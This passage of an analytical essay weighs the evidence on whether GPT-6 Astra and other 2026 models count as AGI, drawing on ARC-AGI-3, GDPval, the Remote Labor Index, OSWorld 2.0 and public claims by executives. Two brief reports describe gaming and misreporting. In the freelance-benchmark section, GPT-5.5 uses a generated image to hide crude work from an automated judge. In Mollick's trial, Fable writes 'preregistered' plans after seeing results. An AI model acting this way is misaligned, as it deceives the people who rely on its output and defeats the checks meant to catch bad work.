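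With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize thought an AI system might eventually solve the games but would need much more exploration than a person. Instead, frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which changes to make in what order. In a separate test it could also run code, and for the maze with patrols it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. The human testers had no such tools, so that test isn't a fair comparison with people. But nobody adjusted Astra from one game to the next, which makes its performance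 some of the best evidence against calling it narrow in Kriuk's sense.

However, the benchmark measures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. It counts moves but not the computing power used to choose them. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 before bonuses. More importantly, the score doesn't adjust for prior experience. Human testers have years of ordinary life and perhaps many video games behind them, while Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read and has had an unknown amount of practice at puzzles. The foundation warned that developers could train models on large numbers of imitation ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI may not have done this, but keeping the real games secret doesn't rule it out.

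If OpenAI did, Astra would have learned less during the test than its score suggests. The result would still mean something after some practice, because each game has its own rules and the designers rejected games that were too similar to one another. People who have played hundreds of video games also pick up the next one faster. Chollet's definition requires adjusting for prior practice, but for a commercial model, nobody outside the company can say how large that adjustment should be.

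### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

In a statement OpenAI published with the launch, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. Yet the foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. ARC Prize says it had made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the complex, open-ended real world.

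That is a good reason to deny that the benchmark is sufficient for AGI. A person can finish one of these games in minutes, and a mistake wastes only a few moves. Summer Yue's agent was handling emails that mattered to someone, and it had to remember an instruction throughout. An agent could also get a perfect score while failing to store new memories, as Hendrycks and colleagues found GPT-5 does, since a player never has to remember a game from the week before.

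Whether an AGI must do well on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the definition of AGI. The foundation defines it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Ordinary people can learn to play these games, so a system that can't learn them does not meet that definition. But 100% would be too high a pass mark, since the average tester apparently scored about half that. We also have to be sure that a system failed because it couldn't learn, and not because of the settings used in the test. OpenAI's settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, which made the tiny scores from March weaker evidence that models couldn't learn.

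Chen and colleagues don't require a general intelligence to learn efficiently, so they would consider success on the benchmark neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence. The benchmark is much closer to Goertzel's requirement from the 2000s that an AGI should work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Astra now does this, even without the examples of play that Goertzel would have let it watch first. It would be odd to keep using that requirement to argue that today's models aren't general.

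### Have the critics moved the standard?

The foundation can fairly say it hasn't broken a promise. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, it described the gap between current AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target" and said that new versions of the benchmark would follow as AI improved. Its original policy was also to use no harness on the official leaderboard, but it now publishes the Provider Adapter scores, a change that, if anything, favoured OpenAI.

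ARC Prize's emphasis has shifted with the results, though. The same paper named models' limited ability to handle new domains as a key argument that they fall short of AGI, and Astra has weakened that argument considerably. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize wrote when scores were still very low, stressed that the games make the same demands as real-world tasks. After Astra's success, ARC Prize stressed how much simpler the games are than the real world, although the two claims can both be true.

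If every ARC benchmark that AI passes only leads to the next one, no score on these benchmarks can show that AGI has arrived. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the foundation's tests as "easy for humans, hard for AI", which suggests a natural stopping point. If the designers could no longer find such tasks, the gap they set out to measure would be gone. The foundation is now considering tests of recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) and open-ended innovation. Most people would do badly at both, so failing them wouldn't show that a system learns less well than an ordinary person.

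Other critics never relied on this benchmark. AGI Society points out that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and that Marcus answered the September claims with his own list of ten tasks. He can remain unconvinced without having changed his standard. Critics who quoted the 0.50% in March as proof that language models can't learn are in a weaker position. They can reject the 99.9% because it came with OpenAI's adapter, but they should accept the 62.7%, which Astra scored in much the same bare set-up that produced the 0.50%.

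## Can agents do most paid work?

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The wording dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it. The idea is older. AGI Society lists an "employment test" by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wanted to judge machines on the jobs people are paid to do. By the latest published scores, agents don't meet OpenAI's definition, though they come much closer on some kinds of work than on others.

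### Autonomous, outperform, most

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to divide up the job, check each stage or repair the result. It can't mean working without any direction, because human employees also have managers. A sensible reading is that the system should need no more supervision than a competent person doing the same work.

"Outperform" is stricter than "match". An agent whose tax return is as good as an accountant's has not outperformed the accountant unless speed and price also count. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether they do, or whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones.

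"Most paid work" could mean most tasks, most occupations or most wages. Paid work also includes physical jobs such as bricklaying and cooking, while the tests below cover only work on a computer. Some newer tests are narrower still. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the test launched in November 2026. The test is useful for comparing the strongest models, but even a score of 100% would not show that a system could do most paid work, because most people work in other fields.

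### Single pieces of office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the kind of document an office worker might produce in a day. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, selected 44 occupations in which at least 60% of tasks are digital, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. They hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices.

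The grader, another expert in the same occupation, sees the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues had 220 of the tasks graded this way. Graders rated the work of the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten experts on 74% of these tasks, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, matched or beat experts on 71% but beat them on only 50%.

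Later results are harder to compare with the human standard. OpenAI now uses an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on it, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives no absolute score for either. On another adaptation of GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means GPT-6 Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra may have stopped working too soon, since it took only 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol.

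GDPval is weak evidence about whether agents can work autonomously. Each prompt contains everything the model needs, the model gets one attempt, and the requirements don't change partway through. The benchmark excludes work that depends on unwritten know-how, proprietary software or talking to other people. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context.

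### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents mostly on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. They collected 240 projects, mainly from workers on the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

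The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. These were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, so Manus had automated only 1.2% of the work by value. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7%. Some videos were far too short, such as one lasting eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

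Newer agents do considerably better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* showed the same ranking in July 2026. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could judge the rest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

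Some of this progress comes from the Center's improved set-up, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two models had $50. Still, GPT-5.5 reached only 6.3% with most of the same help, so the better set-up alone doesn't explain Fable 5's score. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra, and the best agent today may well score higher.

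Human judges are expensive, but replacing them makes the scores unreliable. When the Center tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. One reason is that an agent can hide bad work from a judge who looks only at the pictures. When asked for a floor plan and realistic views of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive view of the room.

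### Long jobs on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) comes closest to what people use OpenClaw for. It has 108 jobs on a computer desktop, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one job, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the company's instructions, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank records, looking up the employee's details in an old report and filling in a badly designed web form. A new email may arrive along the way and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another language model.

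Jobs have an average of about 27 checkpoints, such as whether the amount on the form is correct. An agent earns partial credit for the checkpoints it gets right. Full completion, also called binary accuracy, counts only jobs with a final score of 1 (*LongHorizon-Harness*, 2026). The table shows results for the best configuration of each of three models in the original study, and a later result from *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

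| Model | Fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer jobs. Partial credit is a fair measure of how useful an agent is to someone who will complete the work herself. For instance, a half-edited video can save an editor several hours. But an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worse than none, because somebody has to find the mistake. Full completion is therefore the better measure of autonomy. Counting only finished jobs also raises the cost of Opus 4.8 from about $72 to roughly $350 per job.

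AGI Society repeats OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but does not specify whether the score counts only fully completed tasks or includes partial credit. If it counts only full completion, Astra more than tripled the best earlier score and can finish most of the benchmark's tasks. If it includes partial credit, Astra improved on Opus 4.8 by about 18 points and may still leave most tasks unfinished. Until we know which it is, we can't use the figure to claim that agents can do most computer work.

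### Why the same model looks expert and incompetent

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The lower setting can't plausibly account for so large a difference.

The type of output is a better explanation. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, and usually produce text or office files. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, which favours animation, product design and music. One project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Language models have been trained on far more reports than 3D models, and an agent can check the wording of a report more easily than the shape of an earbud.

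Brand and Burnham also suggest that the freelance projects are harder for agents because they take people longer. This explanation now looks weaker, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents did not succeed less often on projects that took people more time. An agent can finish some projects in minutes that take people many hours, such as coding, while current agents can't do others that are quick for a professional, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

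On OSWorld 2.0, agents did much worse on longer jobs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The two findings are compatible because jobs can take a person a long time for different reasons. A freelancer may spend a week on small visual details that an agent generates all at once. A long expense claim involves many steps that depend on one another, so the agent has to remember at the end what it learned at the beginning.

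The tests also differ in how much the agent has to find out. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the necessary information and little else. APEX-Agents, a test based on banking, consulting and law, adds irrelevant files and abandoned drafts. Its tasks take experts only two hours on average, yet Brand and Burnham put the best score in February at 30%, far below the 74% on GDPval. Some of that gap is probably because APEX-Agents' designers adjusted tasks to make them hard for models. But agents showed a similar weakness on OSWorld 2.0, which hides information in old records and sends new messages during the job. They handled buttons and code well, but lost track of constraints, missed messages and guessed when they should have asked.

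GDPval shows that models have the knowledge and writing skill that many office jobs require, but not that they could hold those jobs. Brand and Burnham think that even if models got perfect scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, people would delegate and check more of their work, but whole professions would not be automated.

### Time horizons

An employer can't judge from an average score how far to trust an agent with a particular job. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to measure this with time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the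 time. Task length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model can run.

Requiring higher reliability can greatly shorten the tasks a model can be trusted with. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours, so its odds of success are even on a task that takes a person four hours, and suppose those odds double each time the task length halves. The odds are then two to one on a two-hour task and four to one, or 80%, on a one-hour task, so the 80% horizon is one hour. For 99% reliability, the task could take a person only about two and a half minutes. The doubling rate is invented, but the example shows why a model with a 50% horizon of four hours might be a poor choice for an unsupervised four-hour job.

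METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model succeeds at nearly all of them, the horizon lies near or beyond the longest tasks, where a few results or a different choice of curve can change the estimate by hours. A correction to METR's statistical method in March had already lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The newest measurements are good evidence that models can do long software tasks, but they don't reliably show how long those tasks can be.

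Time-horizon results also don't carry over to all paid work. They are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for the model. The Center for AI Safety accepts this assumption for fields such as coding, but its results show that it doesn't hold for freelance work in general.

### Ninety-nine per cent per step

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors can also be applied to the steps of a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets 100 steps in a row right is:

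0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Opus 4.7 needed 318 actions on average for an OSWorld 2.0 job when it took them one at a time. With that many actions, the chance would be 4%, but Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the jobs in that setting.

Like LeCun's version, the formula leaves out error correction, which makes a large difference. If the agent corrects nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to about 90%. If it corrects half of them, the chance is about 61%.

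The errors clearly aren't independent either. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the partial credit on OSWorld 2.0. If it had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would have fully completed fewer than one job in ten million, but it completed a fifth of the jobs. Its successes cluster because some jobs suit it much better than others. An early misunderstanding can also ruin a dozen later steps, in which case correcting it fixes them all.

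On OSWorld 2.0, every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. This seems to be partly a habit that people can change. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work rigorously, it looked at images of its finished documents in 97% of cases, up from 15%. This change and a few others, including choosing the best of four attempts, raised its win rate by about five percentage points. In the freelance tests, the Center for AI Safety also got better results when a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would. OpenClaw's standard prompt already tells the model to check its work, but an independent critic is probably more effective, since the Center found that agents tend to overrate their own work.

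Correcting a mistake only helps if the agent notices it in time. In one OSWorld 2.0 job, an agent published a software project along with a secret access key someone had left in a file. The project was published successfully, so an ordinary check for errors would have found nothing. Deleting the key afterwards would not help if someone had already copied it. For an agent with access to email and bank accounts, whether it makes irreversible errors matters more than its overall error rate.

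### Are jobs a fair test of intelligence?

A tool can be economically valuable without being general. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the other jobs they retrained for. Conversely, a bright eighteen-year-old who has never used design software has general intelligence but would fail nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index.

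Both examples count against treating work as a direct measure of intelligence. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* offers a different definition, "generally smarter than humans". A system that reasoned better than any person but lacked the tools or persistence to finish a job would meet this definition but not the charter's.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that an AI system able to do all current remote work, without being specially adapted to it, would probably have the general skills needed for new jobs as well. That is persuasive for "all", but less so for "most". A collection of specialised programs might satisfy the charter's definition, and Gubrud's, without having those general skills. If a new occupation appeared, engineers would have to build another program, whereas a person could start training for it right away.

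Low scores need the same caution. An agent that fails 84% of freelance projects may still have broader abilities than any single freelancer, because no freelancer could do all of the jewellery design, animation and music either. But failing these projects is weaker evidence against the eighteen-year-old's general ability than against the agent's, because she has had no training in design.

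## The declarations of late 2026 and the tests put to them

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Neither man tied his claim to a test, so others had to choose tests afterwards.

### What Brockman said, and for whom

During the briefing, Brockman was more careful than his closing line suggests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his prediction that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and that "it might be about this model". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports him saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once expected, and that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first.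 He gave his own opinion most plainly on the day of the launch, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Some headlines presented this as OpenAI's position. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the phrase to OpenAI in its title, but the article makes clear that Brockman was stating a personal belief and leaving users to decide for themselves. When a journalist asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's launch page doesn't call Astra AGI, as Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans*. The company's official X account also listed benchmarks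 without using the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Reports that OpenAI formally declared AGI are wrong. But the difference between a formal declaration and what Brockman said is smaller than it sounds, because he was speaking as president at the company's own event. OpenAI got much of the publicity that a declaration would have brought, without having to defend a definition of AGI.

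The Next Web also reports that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems "generally smarter than humans", but the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In the other accounts, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and left the judgement to his listeners, so the AGI Society is probably right that he gave no definition.

The AGI Society links Greg Brockman's "I do think we're there" to an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, but the sentence isn't in the transcript. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun. He expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to "cross most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting other people's opinions, and he didn't commit to Astra as the model that would cross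 the threshold.

In the interview, Brockman treated it as a detail whether a system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes, as long as it adapts to its user, and he thinks notes have worked "unreasonably far". By that standard, OpenClaw's memory files would count as memory. He also said that some of the skill files OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written during the year now made Astra perform worse, because the model found better methods by itself. If he is right, Astra needs less human know-how than earlier models did, which is what Kriuk means by becoming less narrow. But Brockman is an executive who was describing his own product in the week he launched it.

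Until April 2026, the term "AGI" also had a legal use in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments. Under the amended deal, the payments run through 2030 regardless of technical progress. The amendment therefore removed a motive for declaring AGI, since a declaration could no longer save OpenAI money, although Tech Trenches finds it telling that Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days later. OpenAI still has the ordinary interest in selling a new model, and it can now use the word loosely without starting a dispute with Microsoft.

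Tech Trenches makes a better point when it notes that the launch materials gave no Astra score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of office work. GDPval comes closer to the charter's definition than OpenAI's other benchmarks. Tech Trenches concedes that the omission proves nothing either way, but it leaves anyone applying the charter's definition to Astra without the most obvious piece of evidence.

### Huang's post

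Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang congratulated OpenAI, said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and promised that 400,000 more would follow. In March he had at least been answering Fridman's definition. Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that this time he did not mention the billion-dollar company.

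Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, because Nvidia gains if customers believe in Astra, both from selling the chips and from the $30 billion it invested in OpenAI in February. Crusoe was raising about $3 billion at the time. On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

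Other people can't check a claim that comes without a definition, so they have to rely on the speaker's credibility. Huang's financial interest therefore matters a great deal, though it doesn't mean he is wrong.

Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide because they reflect too many things at once. He prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, which by his rule of thumb should rise about one percentage point for each extra point of expected growth. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%, and they are nowhere near that. He also cites two MIT economists who found that long-term Treasury yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. Investors evidently don't expect an economic transformation soon.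 They may doubt what the models can do or expect companies to adopt them slowly, and the yields are consistent with either.

Halperin's other piece of evidence is an everyday task. He asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours".

### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It found that none of these tests is generally accepted. According to ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts there will ever be a generally accepted test, because of the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

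Apart from the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ARC Prize doesn't accept as proof of AGI, most of the results come from OpenAI. They include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1%. These benchmarks differ in difficulty and none has a pass mark for general intelligence, so 97.6% can't be read as a pass or 41.4% as a fail.

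Some of the oldest proposals had no Astra result. For the Turing test, the society's table has only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. Nobody can safely infer Astra's result from these, because even one model's result can change greatly with its instructions. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 passed for the human only about half as often without its persona prompt.

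The table has the same entry for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something that its designers can't explain from its design. This is close to what Vannacci demanded in his letter to Nature, and it has a similar problem, because the result depends on how detailed the explanation must be. Almost any poem by a language model passes if the explanation must show step by step how the model arrived at it, which researchers can't yet do, but no poem will ever pass if it is enough to point out that the model predicts text.

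The survey that the society draws on also lists tests such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra can't attempt this without a robot, and the robot might be the cause of a failure. The test matters only if AGI includes housework as well as intellectual work, and in that case it is still open whether Astra would pass.

The most striking result of that week was OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians had not yet independently scrutinised the proof when the society wrote.

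The AGI Society therefore warns against crediting Astra with the combined achievements of several systems. If one model proves theorems, another talks like a person and a third keeps accounts, then "AI" can do all three, but an office that bought only the third model couldn't use it to prove a theorem. Adding up the results of separate systems would have made AI look general long ago, with Deep Blue for chess and AlphaFold for proteins. The objection would not apply to a single product that sent each request to the model that handled it best, because the user would then have one system with all three abilities. But the model that wrote the proof was internal to OpenAI, so Astra's customers couldn't use it.

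### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

When Marcus replied to Huang, he pointed to a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. Marcus and Brundage describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people, apparently in the order they are listed.

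| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short obituaries without invented facts; master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
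| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The rules prevent ten completely separate systems from winning the bet by adding up their results. Engineers may still tailor a system to each task, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Kriuk would call a system rather narrow if it needed ten weeks of human help for every new task. A panel of judges makes the final decision, and may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it.

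A threshold of eight is so demanding that hardly any human could meet it. A system that did all six ordinary and expert tasks would still lose the bet, since it would also need two from the last row. Even the "ordinary" tasks are uneven in difficulty, because Marcus and Brundage later specified that the obituaries should be as good as those in the New York Times. Most well-educated adults have never written a usable screenplay, yet Roytburg presents the list, including the Oscar-calibre screenplay, as things that a well-educated adult can do.

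Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus moved the debate to these tasks even though he had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because the bet is ten months older than that definition, so Marcus can't have invented it to exclude Astra. He and Brundage also claim less for the list than Marcus's supporters and critics tend to assume. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but did not say that a system that succeeds on fewer must be narrow.

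In early September, Marcus said that AI had managed none of the tasks, "AFAIK" (as far as he knew), in a remark quoted in a Physics Forums thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*. He added that he would like to see what Astra could do. Two of the tasks look within reach. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video-game task, although those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. Astra also helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet calls for 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The count is therefore zero partly because nobody had run some of the tests, though the models probably can't yet write a Pulitzer-calibre book.

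### Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked more informally in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, whether Claude Fable 5.2 was AGI. Anthropic had given him early access to the model. He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at the majority of intellectual work a person can do on a computer. He pointed out that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, since computer work is only one part of those jobs.

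Mollick first asked Fable for a video that would impress his readers. Fable made one from a single prompt, and he judged it at the level of a human expert working with code alone. He then asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a knob and a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for this. Fable studied the keyboard's software, figured out how to control the lights and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try. This resembles Steinberger's voice message in Marrakesh, except that Mollick saw the result for himself.

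Fable considered 22 ideas for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. It chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning, and it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. It estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened because he worried that customers would pay for something poor. He concluded that if AGI means running a business independently and consistently, "we are likely not there yet".

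Fable also turned W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course into a website covering 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game with bells to ring. Later, the model confidently explained the rhythm of poems without checking what Auden had written about them. Mollick had to point out each of these problems himself, after which Fable could fix it in minutes.

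The research project went wrong in a similar way. Fable chose a question about company registration, found the data and estimated that new registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

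Because of these results, Mollick settled on "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". Jaggedness used to mean mainly that a model was excellent at one task and hopeless at the next. In Mollick's trial, much of the unevenness was within a single task. A paper had a clever research design but was unreadable, and a course had sound scholarship but was dull. This is harder to manage, because an employer can keep a model away from tasks it does badly, but if the weak part could be anywhere in a piece of work, someone competent has to check all of it.

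Mollick writes that the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors, but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. He had told Fable to preregister the study, which means publishing the hypothesis and methods before looking at the results so that nobody can adjust them to fit. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. The model failed to carry out a clear instruction, which is different from a lapse of taste.

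Mollick also chose the trial's handful of projects himself and had nobody else's work to compare them with. In GDPval, experts ranked unlabelled documents, whereas Mollick knew he was looking at Fable's work. He relied partly on other AI models to check it, and he admits that no human has fully checked the research paper. He often makes comparisons with students, who are not the "human experts" in his definition. A few successes can show that a model is capable of something, but showing that it matches experts on *most* tasks would require a representative sample. Marcus had complained at Astra's launch that enthusiasts got an advance look while sceptics did not. The same selection may have affected this trial, although Mollick reports the failures in useful detail.

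His label doesn't show how much the models have improved. He had already suggested "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 for o3 and Gemini 2.5, two much weaker models (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025).

Goertzel was less impressed when he used Astra. He told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. By Mollick's definition, however, doing what an expert can do is enough, and greater speed isn't required.

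### Is the term empty?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think arguments like these can't be settled because the term "AGI" has no definite meaning. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call it "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the companies trying to build AGI. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit.

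Brockman's remarks fit their description well. A "spiritual concept" that listeners may apply as they see fit can't be tested, and neither can Huang's post. But the objection goes too far if it covers every use of the term. Hendrycks and colleagues specify ten abilities and how to score them, and by their count GPT-5 fell well short of AGI. Their claim isn't vague, even if a reader disputes the weights. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language opens up an unlimited range of other tasks. They reach different verdicts because Hendrycks and colleagues require a certain level in each ability, while Agüera y Arcas mainly requires breadth. A word can have more than one standard and still be meaningful, as "adult" does in the United States, where a nineteen-year-old is old enough to vote but too young to buy beer.

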